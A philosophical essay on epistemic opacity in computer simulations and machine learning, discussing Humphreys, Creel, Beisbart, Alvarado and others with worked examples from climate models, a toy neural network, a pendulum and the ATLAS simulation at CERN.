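# Opacity Built into Systems and the Limits of Technical Expertise

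## What it means for a process to be opaque

The term "epistemic opacity" comes from the philosophy of science, and "epistemic" means relating to knowledge. A process is opaque to someone who can see its inputs and outputs but does not know, or cannot understand, something important about how it turns one into the other. Philosophers have used the term mainly for computer simulations and, more recently, for machine learning, and many start from the definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). Some opacity has an ordinary explanation, such as a company keeping its code secret or the person reading the code never having learned to program. The disputed cases are those in which an expert with full access still cannot account for the result.

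Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, takes his example of such a case from HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office. In one published application of the model, the global average sea level rises by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Suppose a scientist holds the complete code, knows the equations and the starting conditions, and has good evidence that the program solves the equations correctly. She can explain the 0.44 metres in a thin sense: this model, started in this state, has this consequence. She still cannot say, without running the model again, what the figure would have been under a different treatment of clouds, or what would have had to differ for it to come out at 0.32. (Running it again takes a lot of computer time, and answers the question for one change only.)

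Beisbart considers this ability to reason about neighbouring cases a central part of understanding why something happened. Climate scientists seem to feel its absence. He cites a 2007 study in which Collins and colleagues varied parameters of their simulations, found only small changes in how efficiently the ocean takes up heat, and said their next step was to find out why.

### Two definitions

According to Humphreys, a process is epistemically opaque to an observer X at a time t exactly when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", so one unknown element is enough. In his second definition, which does not refer to a time, a process is *essentially* opaque to X exactly when it is impossible for X, "given the nature of X", to know all of those elements. He introduced this distinction in 2009. In his 2004 book, *Extending Ourselves*, he used only the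 unqualified term and attributed the opacity of simulations to the fact that "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in Beisbart).

The process in these definitions is the run itself. Humphreys holds that code becomes a simulation only when a machine runs it, and San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, concludes that equations and algorithms are not opaque in themselves. Humphreys also remarks that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to a model's equations. But if the process is the run, then strictly the exact solution would replace the old process with a new one, and the old run would remain as opaque as before.

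X can be anyone or anything that can know things. Humphreys mostly has humans in mind, and he adds that forming a group does not help, since no group can in practice reproduce the computations in most simulations either. Writers often call a simulation opaque without saying to whom, and Beisbart suggests taking them to mean that it is opaque to a scientist of average ability.

The first kind of opacity is relative to a time t, so it can end if X studies the process and learns how it works. Essential opacity is not relative to a time because, as San Pedro points out, it depends on X's capacities and not on her current state of knowledge. A process that is essentially opaque to X is therefore opaque to her at every time. The converse is false, since a person may never learn how a program works even though she could have learned it in a week.

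"Epistemically relevant elements" is the loosest part of the definition. Humphreys says that which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process, and that a step one mathematician needs in a proof may be too trivial for another. Zednik (2019) is more specific in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. He says an element is, for example, a step or a momentary change of state, and it is relevant if the observer can cite it to explain another element or the output. Different observers therefore need to know different elements. In his example of a bank's system for assessing loan risk, the teller needs to know what sort of data goes into each field and which output to pass on, while the engineer needs to know the variables in between.

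Beisbart objects that this part of the definition is too unclear to support the claim that simulations are opaque. Large elements, such as the state of the model at one date, are plainly relevant, but there are few enough of them for a scientist to know. Nobody can know all the small elements, such as single additions, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Opacity follows only if the elements are both numerous and needed. The objection seems right at least in that nobody can apply the definition before saying what X wants the knowledge for. A workable reading is that an element is relevant when X needs it to justify or to understand the result, though justifying and understanding may require different elements.

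San Pedro and Zednik read the phrase "given the nature of X" differently. San Pedro takes X's nature to be a fixed set of capacities that sets a minimum level of opacity, which X cannot reduce by study. Zednik takes "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, with X's limited time, money and computing power, in which case better techniques can reduce what is impossible for X to know. Humphreys' text probably fits Zednik's reading better, because he argues from what humans can do in practice and dismisses as a fantasy the suggestion of a future computer that calculates every state instantly. On that reading, "essential" is weaker than it sounds, since a process can be essentially opaque to humans as they are now equipped and clear to some other observer. The philosophers Boge and Grünke use "fundamental opacity" for opacity that holds for every observer at every time. That is a much stronger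 condition, and Humphreys' definitions do not imply that any process meets it.

Humphreys' ideal of transparency is a process that one can divide into modular steps. In a passage of his 2004 book that Creel quotes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, he requires the steps to be "methodologically acceptable both individually and in combination with others". The second half of this condition is the difficult one. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist called Susan who has checked every computation in a run and found no mistake. She knows that some variable rose above 1 at a certain step and what value every variable had at the step before. She may still fail to see which of those earlier values was the reason for the rise, or how an error at that point would have affected later steps. Susan meets Humphreys' ideal if "in combination" requires only that the steps together give a correct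 result, but not if it requires a grasp of how they produce it.

### Programs, simulations and networks

An algorithm, such as long division, is a procedure with steps so definite that someone can follow it without using judgement. A program is an implementation of an algorithm, and programmers can implement the same algorithm in many different ways. They write source code, in a language that people can read. Another program, called a compiler, translates the source code into compiled code, the elementary instructions that the processor carries out. The translation typically removes all of the comments and most of the names that help a human reader, so a person who has only the compiled code has every step but very little help in understanding what the steps do.

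The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. The equations of a climate model describe air and water that change continuously. Programmers divide space into cells and time into short intervals, and the program calculates the state at each interval from the state before. Some things, such as clouds, are too small or too complex for the cells to represent, so modellers substitute a simpler mathematical description, a method called parametrisation. They do not choose its settings on theoretical grounds alone. With a time step of 30 minutes, which Beisbart reports for climate models of this type, simulating the 110 years from 1990 to 2100 takes about 1.9 million steps, each covering every cell of the grid.

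A neural network is a different sort of program, made up of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the total. In the original version, the perceptron of 1958, a unit output 1 if the total reached a threshold and 0 otherwise. A common rule today keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with 0.

Here is a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, two units in the middle, and one output y:

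- h₁ = x₁ + x₂, with a negative total replaced by 0
- h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, with a negative total replaced by 0
- y = h₁ + v·h₂

All the weights are 1 except v, the weight on the second middle unit. If both inputs are 1 and v is −1, then h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1, and y = 2 − 1 = 1. The table gives all four possible cases for two values of v.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y if v = −1 | y if v = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
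| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If v is −1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. If v is −2, the output is 1 whenever exactly one input is 1.

Nobody has to choose v by hand. In training by gradient descent, a program compares the network's output with the output its makers want, works out how the error would change if each weight went up slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose the makers want "exactly one" and v starts at −1. The first three cases are already right. In the fourth, y is 1 where it should be 0, so the squared error is 1. The slope of that error with respect to v is 2 × (y − 0) × h₂ = 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. With a step size of 0.25, v moves from −1 to −1 − 0.25 × 2 = −1.5, the output falls to 0.5, and the squared error falls to 0.25. The next slope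 is 1, so v moves to −1.75. Each further step halves the remaining distance to −2. (Other weights stay fixed here to keep the sums short; real training normally moves all of them at once, over a great many examples.)

Every line of this is school arithmetic, but no line states the idea "exactly one", and the number −2 alone would not suggest it. A reader can get the idea from the table, or by noticing that h₂ is above 0 only when both inputs are 1 and that 2 is then subtracted from the output. With 100 such inputs, the table would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros, so only the second method would be practical. The makers of a large network would also find it harder to work out what the network does than the reader of this one, who saw the weights chosen for a purpose. Zednik observes that developers in machine learning choose the general design, the learning algorithm and the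 data, but do not typically decide the weights' final values.

### Three levels of transparency

Creel argues that asking whether a system is transparent conflates three things an observer might know about it. She considers only people who already have the skill and the access, setting aside lack of training and secrecy, two of the kinds of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in machine learning.

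Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. For the small network, it is knowing that the output marks "exactly one". Creel's example of a system that lacks it is a climate model full of kludges, which she takes from the philosophers Lenhard and Winsberg. A kludge is a local repair that makes the program work but has no basis in theory. Enough of these repairs can change what the model's algorithm is, though the model may still look as if it follows a tidy high-level one.

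Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements the algorithm, which in the small network means seeing what h₂ contributes. Being able to read the code is not enough. CLASS and CAMB, two standard software packages in cosmology, implemented the same function, and users did not know about coding errors until a team compared the packages' results.

Run transparency is knowing what happened when a program ran on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons, and someone who studied only the program would never find the resulting error.

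Creel holds that an observer can have any one of the three kinds of transparency without the others. She uses this against Humphreys, whom she reads as expecting that decomposing a program into steps would also reveal its high-level algorithm. The small network supports her on that point, since a person could do all the sums correctly without recognising the algorithm they carry out. Her claim is harder to accept for structural transparency. If this is knowledge of how the code realises an algorithm, it seems to require at least some idea of which algorithm that is.

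The phrase "algorithmic transparency" has several meanings. Creel once uses it for her first level. Lenhard, and Boge and Grünke, use it for a condition that is much easier to meet, namely that written rules, open to inspection, fix every step of the process. (The computer scientist Zachary Lipton uses it for transparency of the learning procedure.) A trained network whose weights are all on file is algorithmically transparent in Lenhard's sense but usually not in Creel's, because its makers can trace each step and still not know how the procedure it has learned arrives at a correct classification. Below, "algorithmic transparency" has Lenhard's sense, and "functional transparency" means Creel's first level.

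Both of Humphreys' definitions mention X, so under either of them a process is opaque only *to* someone. They leave open why it is opaque to her. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that accounts in this tradition always locate the reason in X, whether in her lack of skill, her poor practice or her nature. He argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from X's limits nor changes with them, so those limits cannot explain it.

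Size shows how hard this is to decide. Creel attributes the structural opacity of large simulations to their size and to their growth by accretion, which are both facts about the program. But size is an obstacle only because X reads slowly and has a limited lifespan. It is unclear whether X, with more time and a better memory, would come to see why the model gave 0.44 metres, or whether something in the process would still prevent it.

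## Which kinds of opacity expertise removes

One can test whether an obstacle to understanding lies in the observer or in the system by holding the system fixed, improving the observer, and seeing whether the opacity shrinks. Improving the observer can mean giving her code that a company kept secret, training her, adding colleagues, or building better tools. Opacity that shrinks is at least partly observer-based, meaning that it comes from a limit of the observer. If some of it stays however much she improves, the remainder may be system-based, meaning that it comes from a property of the system, or she may not have found the right tool yet.

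The system has to stay fixed because almost any program becomes clearer if someone rewrites it. Comments and manuals count as help for the observer, since the program runs the same without them.

### Secrecy, illiteracy and mismatch

In a 2016 paper on machine learning, Burrell separated three kinds of opacity: secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between how learning algorithms work and how people reason. Even an expert who has the code and can read it may face this mismatch, because the algorithm optimises a very large number of quantities together, while people reason about a few meaningful ones at a time.

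If a bank publishes the code and data behind its loan decisions, those decisions are no longer secret, though a customer who cannot program is hardly better off. Technical expertise is a poor substitute for disclosing the code and data, because without them a skilled outsider can do little more than send in applications and compare the answers.

Training removes illiteracy more or less by definition, but it can take years. The customer could instead hire an expert who understands the decision, but would then have to rely on the expert's account of it.

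Mismatch is harder to judge because Burrell's description mentions both the optimisation and human reasoning, and leaves open which one causes the opacity. An observer who could keep ten thousand quantities in mind at once might not notice any mismatch. If only a few of those quantities matter, a tool that picked them out would help an ordinary human. Boge argues that AI systems are opaque in a further way, since it remains unclear what information they extract from their data.

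### Social, technological and mathematical sources

Kaminski, Resch and Küster sorted the opacity of simulations by its source in an article for *Arbeit und Spiel*, the 2018 yearbook of Friedrich, Gehring and colleagues. Boge and Grünke summarise the three sources in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*. Social opacity arises because scientists build on one another's work, for instance by using software libraries that they did not write and have never looked into. Technological opacity comes from the equipment, here the computer hardware, which few of its users understand in depth. Mathematical opacity has an internal part, the difficulty of the mathematical problem itself, and an external part, the code written to solve it.

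Technological opacity is easy to reduce. Some engineer knows how the processor works, and a scientist who suspects a hardware fault can repeat the run on another machine. The same is true of a microscope. Kaminski and colleagues consider the social and technological sources of opacity highly relevant to simulation but not unique to it, and they regard only mathematical opacity as new.

Adding colleagues can reduce social opacity and increase it at the same time. If a climate team hires a chemist, somebody on the team now understands the chemistry code, but everyone else has one more component to take on trust. So the result of the test depends on whether the observer is the team or one of its members. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, describes this change over several decades. When few people built climate models, a scientist could claim to know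 her own model completely. Today no member of a development team fully knows how a leading model got its present design, settings and tests.

Boge and Grünke read Kaminski and colleagues as doubting that teams and tools can make simulations transparent. Boge and Grünke agree that each added person or tool may bring in new opacity, but they think the remaining opacity can become almost negligible if team members communicate well and use their tools skillfully.

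The external part of mathematical opacity responds to ordinary checking. A scientist can run the code on problems with known answers, or shorten the time step and see whether the result changes. The internal part is more stubborn, and San Pedro has an example simple enough to write out. A pendulum of length L hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, and gravity accelerates falling objects at a rate g. The angle then changes according to

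θ″ = −(g/L) · sin θ,

where θ″ is the rate at which the speed of the swing changes. San Pedro treats this as an equation that needs a numerical simulation, with all the opacity that brings. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. Putting θ in its place gives an equation with a simple solution, for a pendulum released at rest from θ₀:

θ(t) = θ₀ · cos(√(g/L) · t).

A reader can learn from this formula without calculating the motion step by step. One full swing takes 2π√(L/g), so a pendulum four times as long takes twice the time, and the width of the swing makes no difference. Beisbart finds this kind of reasoning about neighbouring cases lacking in climate models.

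San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge can reduce opacity and sometimes eliminate it. But the expert in his example changes the process by replacing sin θ with θ. At 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), θ exceeds sin θ by less than 0.2 per cent, but at 1 radian (about 57 degrees) the difference is nearly 19 per cent and the simpler formula is wrong. San Pedro notes that such simplifications may replace opacity with uncertainty about the model. He adds that the expert knowledge may itself be opaque, in which case the opacity has only moved from the process to that knowledge.

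Mathematicians can solve the original pendulum equation exactly, for swings of any size, using elliptic functions, which many scientists never learn. A scientist who learns them can understand more of the same equation. Training can therefore remove at least some internal opacity, although no one has a comparable formula for a climate model.

### Entangled climate models

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that a problem they call confirmation holism makes "analytic understanding" of complex climate models extremely difficult or impossible, even for the people who build them. Confirmation holism means roughly that evidence for or against a model bears on the whole model, not on its parts one by one. A scientist has analytic understanding, in the definition O'Loughlin quotes, when she can identify how much each sub-model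 contributes to the successes and failures of the whole.

Their argument rests on three features of the models. One is "fuzzy modularity". The parts for the atmosphere, the ocean and the clouds exchange values throughout a run, so each part's behaviour depends on the others. Modellers build and test a new part inside the existing model.

Another source of opacity is the kludge, an adjustment made to improve the whole model as it stands at the time. Suppose the ocean part of a climate model makes the surface 2 degrees too warm, and someone adjusts the clouds to cool it by 2 degrees. The surface temperature is now right, but only because two errors cancel. A scientist who later fixes the ocean part will make the surface 2 degrees too cold, and may well conclude that her fix was the mistake.

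Lenhard and Winsberg call the remaining feature "generative entrenchment", a term they take from the philosopher William Wimsatt. Later parts come to depend on earlier ones, including kludges, which makes the earlier ones hard to change. This is a familiar problem with legacy code, which people inherit and keep using, often long after those who wrote it have left. Some global climate models, for example, combine ocean and atmosphere models that different people wrote for other purposes, with different grids and coastlines.

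The demand to know the *extent* of each part's contribution is stronger than it looks, because that extent can depend on the order in which the parts are changed. Suppose a model's output is A × B, where A and B come from two sub-models. In the old version A is 2 and B is 3, which gives the correct output of 6. In the new version A is 4 and B is 6, which gives 24, an error of 18. If a scientist changes A first, the output rises from 6 to 12, so A accounts for 6 of the error and B for the other 12. If she changes B first, B accounts for 6 and A for 12. Both calculations are correct. If the output were A + B, the order would make no difference.

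She could adopt a rule, such as averaging the two answers to get 9 each, but no amount of skill would uncover a true share that both calculations had missed. When parts interact in this way, the failure to find exact shares isn't a gap in anyone's knowledge. O'Loughlin's complaint that analytic understanding is an obscure notion supports the same conclusion. Whenever scientists trace an error to the clouds, he says, a defender of Lenhard and Winsberg can reply that the clouds produced it only together with the rest of the model, and that nobody has shown whether they caused all of the error or half of it. No example could then count against the claim, though Lenhard and Winsberg clearly treat examples as relevant.

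Scientists have diagnosed errors in climate models more than once, if a diagnosis only has to identify the part that mainly causes the error. O'Loughlin describes a model at the National Center for Atmospheric Research that gave surface temperatures that were too high after its developers put in new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times with different configurations and concluded that the parts that produce clouds were the main cause, because clouds form in response to aerosols (fine particles in the air). He also describes a 1995 study of 15 models by Gleckler and colleagues. In some of these models, the implied flow of heat through the ocean went the wrong way at some southern latitudes. The team suspected the clouds and replaced the models' values for the effect of clouds on radiation with corrections from observations. This corrected the direction of the heat flow in the southern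 hemisphere, which is decent evidence for the diagnosis, though the team did not examine how each model represented clouds.

Lenhard and Winsberg took their own evidence from projects that compare many models. In the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which began in 1989, 31 modelling groups ran their models under the same conditions. The organisers hoped to attribute the strengths and weaknesses of models to their parts, and a review of the project conceded that some errors remained unexplained. O’Loughlin replies that this evidence does not fit a claim about single models. The models in the project differed in many ways at once, whereas the climate scientist Stephen Schneider had urged in 1979 that anyone looking for causes should change one thing at a time. Knowledge of how each group had tuned its model also tended to stay with that group. The social source may therefore explain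 the failures as well as entanglement does. (The project also led to 26 diagnostic subprojects, several of which did identify sources of error.)

All of this suggests that explaining a model's errors is "extremely difficult" rather than "impossible." The 300 runs needed a lot of computing time and people who knew the model's inner workings, and they explained one error. Newer errors are also hard to explain. Several models in a recent round of comparisons missed the consensus range for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and according to *Fixing High ECS Models* (2022) it is not easy to understand why.

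### Newman's objection

Newman (2015) argues in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* that the holism Lenhard and Winsberg describe arises because modellers have failed to apply sound and well-established methods of software engineering. He favours this explanation over two others, that the holism is unavoidable in modelling complex systems and that it belongs to the customs of climate science.

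How opaque a program is depends largely on its architecture, the basic decisions about how to divide it into components and how these communicate. If the divisions are clean, a programmer can understand, test and replace one component without studying the rest. Newman grants that nobody can check every route a run might take through a large program, but he says nobody needs to if the software is well designed. On this view, opacity comes from poor design rather than size.

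Newman cites as evidence a 2011 study by Li and colleagues of defects in a large, long-lived software system. Defects that spanned several components needed more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects in one component, and they were 6 to 8 times as likely to survive from one release to the next. He also draws on the idea of technical debt, which programmers take on when they use a shortcut to get a system working, leaving themselves or their successors with errors and maintenance later. Newman argues that in a simulation, opacity is another of these later consequences.

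Newman also objects to what Humphreys infers from opacity. Humphreys takes it as evidence for a theory of knowledge that no longer centres on humans and recognises computational tools as a superior authority. Newman finds it perverse to give a program more authority because its makers failed to divide it properly, and he points out that experimental science and software engineering both depend on local scepticism. This objection seems right, but it concerns how far to trust an opaque program and doesn't show that the opacity can be removed.

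Newman's argument is hard to apply to existing models because his remedy changes the system. If he is correct, someone could have written a clearer climate model, and simulations need not be opaque to humans. But a scientist who inherits the unclear model still has to understand that one. She can make some progress without altering it. Alexander and Easterbrook, for instance, found few descriptions of the high-level design of climate models, and used software to extract diagrams of the architecture of eight of them from the code. But if a programmer set a value decades ago and never recorded why, her successors can vary it to learn what it does, but probably can't recover the reason, however skilled they are.

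Newman's evidence also doesn't show that better engineering would disentangle a climate model. The study by Li and colleagues covered commercial software and showed that entangled defects take a lot of work to fix. In the example above, programmers could keep the two sub-models in separate files, and A and B would still be entangled because they are multiplied. Oceans and clouds affect each other, so a model that kept them apart would be clearer but wrong. It is also not obvious that climate modellers write bad code. Pipitone and Easterbrook compared three climate models with three open-source projects and found that the climate models had relatively few defects for their size, though they warned that differences in how teams record defects could have distorted the comparison. Newman's argument is much more persuasive about opacity caused by kludges and old shortcuts than about opacity caused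 by interaction.

### The ATLAS simulation at CERN

A large simulation that its makers document and test thoroughly would help show how much of the opacity is due to neglect. Boge and Grünke offer an example from particle physics. Physicists at ATLAS, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which collides protons, use simulations to design equipment, guide their searches, and estimate the background against which they look for rare events.

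The simulation has two main stages. An event generator computes the collision between two constituents of the protons, the shower of particles that follows, the formation of composite particles called hadrons from that shower, and the decay of the unstable ones. A detector simulation then computes how the remaining particles interact with the detector's materials. The equations for the initial collision come mostly from fundamental theory, but hadrons form at energies too low for the usual method of approximation, so physicists choose among several models with adjustable parameters. Some parts of the detector simulation are functions fitted to data.

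The roughly 250,000 lines of code specific to the ATLAS simulation come with about 70,000 lines of comments, as well as manuals and wikis. Three automated systems tested the software. One ran every day on a cluster at University College London and took several hours. Another tested the nightly builds, which are versions assembled automatically while the code is still at an early stage.

Boge and Grünke count as epistemically relevant only what helps to justify or understand the output, and most single lines of code do neither. They argue that, by this standard, the physicists achieve a good deal of transparency. The tests check components individually and in combination, so the physicists do not have to judge the simulation by its overall behaviour alone. Lenhard had described simulations generally as having to be judged that way.

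According to Boge and Grünke, the physicists also gain insight because they deliberately based each part of the program on a physical model and could study how the models relate before anyone programmed them. For example, the calculation of the initial collision and the calculation of the shower can both produce the same final state, which would then count twice. To prevent this double counting, the program uses a rule based on probability to reject some events in the overlap, so that each configuration counts once. Someone who knows this can tell, without running the simulation, that it would contain too many events of that type if the rule were removed.

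Some things remain opaque. Boge and Grünke mention certain sources of error, the difficulty of determining the best models and parameters in advance, and the uncertainty that comes from combining them. The documentation is extensive but often sloppy, and so many people have contributed code that a puzzled user cannot just ask a small group of developers. Still, Boge and Grünke conclude that these simulations count as highly opaque only if one sets a low standard for what is relevant.

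That conclusion depends heavily on their standard of relevance. A physicist can ignore most of the code when she wants to know whether the simulation is good enough to estimate a background, but many of the ignored details matter again if she wants to know why one simulated particle stopped where it did. The evidence also comes from the collaboration's own 2005 and 2010 documents, and we cannot tell from the existence of comments and tests how much any individual physicist understands.

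Even so, the case supports Newman in one respect. Software on this scale can be fairly clear to its users if its makers design, document and test it with care. Boge and Grünke also suggest two reasons why climate science might not be able to do the same, neither of which has much to do with software engineering. Particle physicists can do controlled experiments, whereas climate scientists mostly have to rely on field observations. Particle physicists also have a solid common theory, the Standard Model, to guide the simulation, while climate models start from rather diverse assumptions. Another advantage for the ATLAS programmers was that their subject already came in separate stages.

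### Degrees of opacity

These results are easier to describe if opacity comes in degrees, as San Pedro argues, than with a plain yes or no. A process can be more opaque to a scientist before she studies it than afterwards, and more opaque to one scientist than to another at the same time. One process can also be more opaque than another to the same person. The sociologist Nicole Saam has tried to measure these differences. HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, reports in *Visiting Scholars Look Inside Simulation's "Black Box"* that she developed a questionnaire and that her team began interviewing groups who run simulations there. She remarks that opacity can look quite different to the head of a project and to a graduate student.

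Disclosure and training can eliminate, or nearly eliminate, the opacity due to secrecy and illiteracy. Testing and documentation at ATLAS greatly reduce the opacity of a very large program for its users' purposes. The opacity of climate models also falls, but more slowly and one error at a time. None of these cases shows where San Pedro's minimum level of opacity lies, because at least part of the opacity that remains in each could be due to work that nobody has done yet. The test is also imperfect, because a change that reduces opacity for a team can increase it for a member, and a simplification can move opacity into the expert's judgement instead of removing it.

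A more deflationary reading of opacity builds on San Pedro's remark that solving an equation numerically differs from evaluating a formula only in that one may take more steps, computer time or effort. On this reading, which goes further than San Pedro does, the opacity of a process to an observer is just the time she would need to check it. Suppose she checks one line of code a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year. The 250,000 lines specific to ATLAS would take her a little over two years. Boge and Grünke put the code that can be relevant to the full simulation at around a million lines, which would take about eight years, and the compiled version at up to a hundred million, which would take about 830 years. Ten people working at her speed would finish each job in a tenth of the time. Any increase in the observer's speed would therefore reduce opacity, and the opacity of a simulation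 would differ from that of a long tax return only in amount.

This works fairly well for justification, where the aim is to make sure that no step contains a mistake, but badly for understanding. Beisbart's imaginary scientist Susan has checked every computation and may still be unable to say why a variable rose. Boge and Grünke, also citing Kaminski and colleagues, similarly argue that carrying out an algorithm does not immediately give insight into it. They add that an equation is usually far easier to understand once its solution is known, and that an observer who could scrutinise every step would have an excellent basis for understanding the rest. So Susan's work would probably be useful, but to understand the results she would have to do more than check them.

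## The argument that some opacity does not depend on the observer

Alvarado's argument is about what explains opacity. He claims that some instances "do not arise from" an agent's limits, "are not responsive to" those limits, and are "therefore not explained by" them. Repeated failures to understand a program cannot alone show that the opacity comes from the system, because a new tool may later help people understand it.

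Alvarado calls these instances "agent-neutral" and "agent-independent" respectively, giving two names for three clauses. His abstract does not explain the pairing, but the names probably go with the two premises. On that reading, opacity is agent-neutral if it does not arise from an observer's limits, and agent-independent if it does not change with them.

### From the premises to the conclusion

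What causes opacity is a separate matter from whether improving the observer would reduce it. Suppose a programmer encrypts a file and forgets the password. Her bad memory caused the problem, but improving her memory now will not bring the password back. Compiled code is hard to read because of the compiler, yet someone with practice at reading such code gets much further than a beginner. Alvarado therefore needs separate evidence for each premise. Improving the observer while the system stays fixed tests whether this reduces the opacity, but gives at best indirect evidence about what caused it.

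To reach his conclusion, Alvarado relies on the plausible principle that if changing one thing makes no difference to another, the first does not explain the second. How well this principle supports his conclusion depends on how large a change he has in mind. For example, the best human long jumpers clear about 9 metres, so training that takes a woman from 5 metres to 8 makes no difference to whether she can cross a 20-metre ditch. Her leg strength still helps explain why she can't, because an animal with legs strong enough to jump 20 metres would get across.

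If "not responsive" means that opacity stays the same however much human observers can improve, the conclusion doesn't follow. It does follow if opacity stays the same however much the observer improves, even beyond human limits. But that premise already says that no observer could reduce the opacity, which is most of what a sceptic would want Alvarado to prove.

### Rounding, patches and training

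The premise about origins is easier to support. Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, describes several ways in which a computer changes the mathematics that people give it. He uses these changes to argue a different point, that a simulation is not a "transparent conveyer", the philosopher Tyler Burge's term for something that passes on content without altering the grounds for believing it. The changes are also good candidates for opacity that does not start with the observer.

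One such change is discretisation, which divides a continuous process into separate steps. Alvarado compares it to drawing a circle as a polygon with more and more sides. With millions of sides nobody could see the difference, but the line never becomes a curve. Modellers often choose a discretisation method for engineering reasons that are not part of the original equations.

Another is patching, which is closely related to the kludge. Programmers override faulty code but leave it in place. Programs also tend to grow simply because they can. Alvarado's example is the Unix command "true", which only reports success. It was originally an empty file but grew to nearly 23,000 bytes between 1979 and 2012.

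His third example is rounding. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and a program starts at 1.00 and adds 0.004 a hundred times. The exact answer is 1.40. The machine's first sum is 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and this repeats at every step, so the result is 1.00. If the program adds the hundred small numbers first, it gets 0.400 without rounding, and then 1.00 + 0.400 = 1.40. Someone who knew only the equation would have no reason to expect the order of the additions to matter.

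The answer is wrong regardless of anyone's abilities or whether anyone looks at it, so to that extent the source is in the machine. But anyone who learns how many digits the machine keeps, and in what order the program adds, can explain the result on paper. Rounding therefore supports the premise about origins but counts against the premise about response, at least in a case this small. Alvarado adds that some of these processes offer no easily identifiable way to correct for the errors they introduce. That may well be true of a large simulation, but it doesn't show that the errors can't be corrected.

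*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar case for neural networks. It distinguishes the opacity of a trained network's predictions from "learning opacity", which concerns the process that produced the network. Researchers can have full access to that process without understanding it. This rules out secrecy as the explanation, and the paper suggests that the opacity might come from properties of the optimisation method. But it could instead come from the researchers' own limits, since even with full access they have limited memories and only the concepts that anyone has thought of so far.

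### Opaque to someone

A more basic objection is that observer-independent opacity makes no sense. According to Zednik, a computing system is never opaque "in and of itself", only to some particular agent. Humphreys' definitions also imply this.

The objection is correct about the definition, but a relation between two things can change because of only one of them. Suppose a bakery one kilometre from a family's home moves to a street five kilometres from the home. Distance is a relation between two places, but it changed because only the bakery moved. In the same way, opacity may require an observer even though something about the process explains why she cannot see through it.

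Zednik's own account is compatible with opacity that does not depend on the observer. One reason he gives for the opacity of machine learning is a property of the network itself. Its parameters may interact nonlinearly and feed back into one another, so knowing their values does little to help anyone predict what the network will do. He also allows that some systems may stay opaque even after people have applied the most powerful techniques. He makes opacity relative because a bank teller and an engineer need different explanations, which does not commit him to saying that either of them is the cause of the opacity.

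The objection limits what "agent-neutral" can mean. The term can still mean that the opacity holds for every observer in some group, but not that it involves no observer at all. People similarly call bacteria invisible without saying whose eyes they mean. The larger the group, the stronger the claim. The group might be all living scientists, all humans, or everything that could ever know anything.

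Recent papers tend to allow that opacity can come from both the system and the observer. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists opacity from the nature of a model, opacity from restricted access, and "perspectival" opacity, which arises only for some users. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) follows Burrell in tying opacity to both systems and users. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) suggests that some causes may lie in neither. It describes Humphreys' opacity as the inability to survey the steps of a process in time for the person who has to decide, and leaves open whether this comes from physical reality or from a judgement about costs and benefits. For example, if a bank gives a loan officer ten minutes to review a decision that would take a week to trace, the opacity depends on the program, her abilities, and the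 deadline, which the bank could change.

### Opacity and fragility

To make the reply more precise, Beisbart proposes treating opacity as a disposition, a standing tendency that appears under certain conditions, in this case a tendency to resist knowledge and understanding. On this view, a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He means scientists who have just built and applied the method, so they know its variables, model and program details, but have not yet spent months experimenting with it.

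He rejects two simpler definitions. If opacity were just a lack of knowledge, a process would be opaque to someone who had never bothered to look at it, even if nothing prevented her from understanding it. Defining opacity as the impossibility of knowing would mean that nobody could ever overcome it, which he considers an unwelcome result. The difficulty of knowing falls between these two and comes in degrees.

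Fragility, the usual philosophical example of a disposition, fits Beisbart's proposal well, though he does not use it. A glass breaks only when something strikes it hard enough, but its material still explains why it shatters in a fall that would only dent a copper cup. When people call a glass fragile, they have an ordinary knock in mind, and Beisbart's average scientist has the same role as that knock. So opacity can have a cause in the process even though it requires an observer, and specifically a standard one.

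The comparison also shows that what counts as "the cause" depends on what one is comparing. If a glass and a copper cup fall from the same table, the difference in results comes from the glass. If two identical glasses fall, one from a centimetre and one from a metre, the difference comes from the height. Both explanations can apply to the same broken glass. Likewise, if a physicist understands the formula for a pendulum's small swings but not a climate model, the difference in understanding comes from the two processes. If some other being could easily understand the same climate model, the difference between its understanding and the physicist's would come from the observers.

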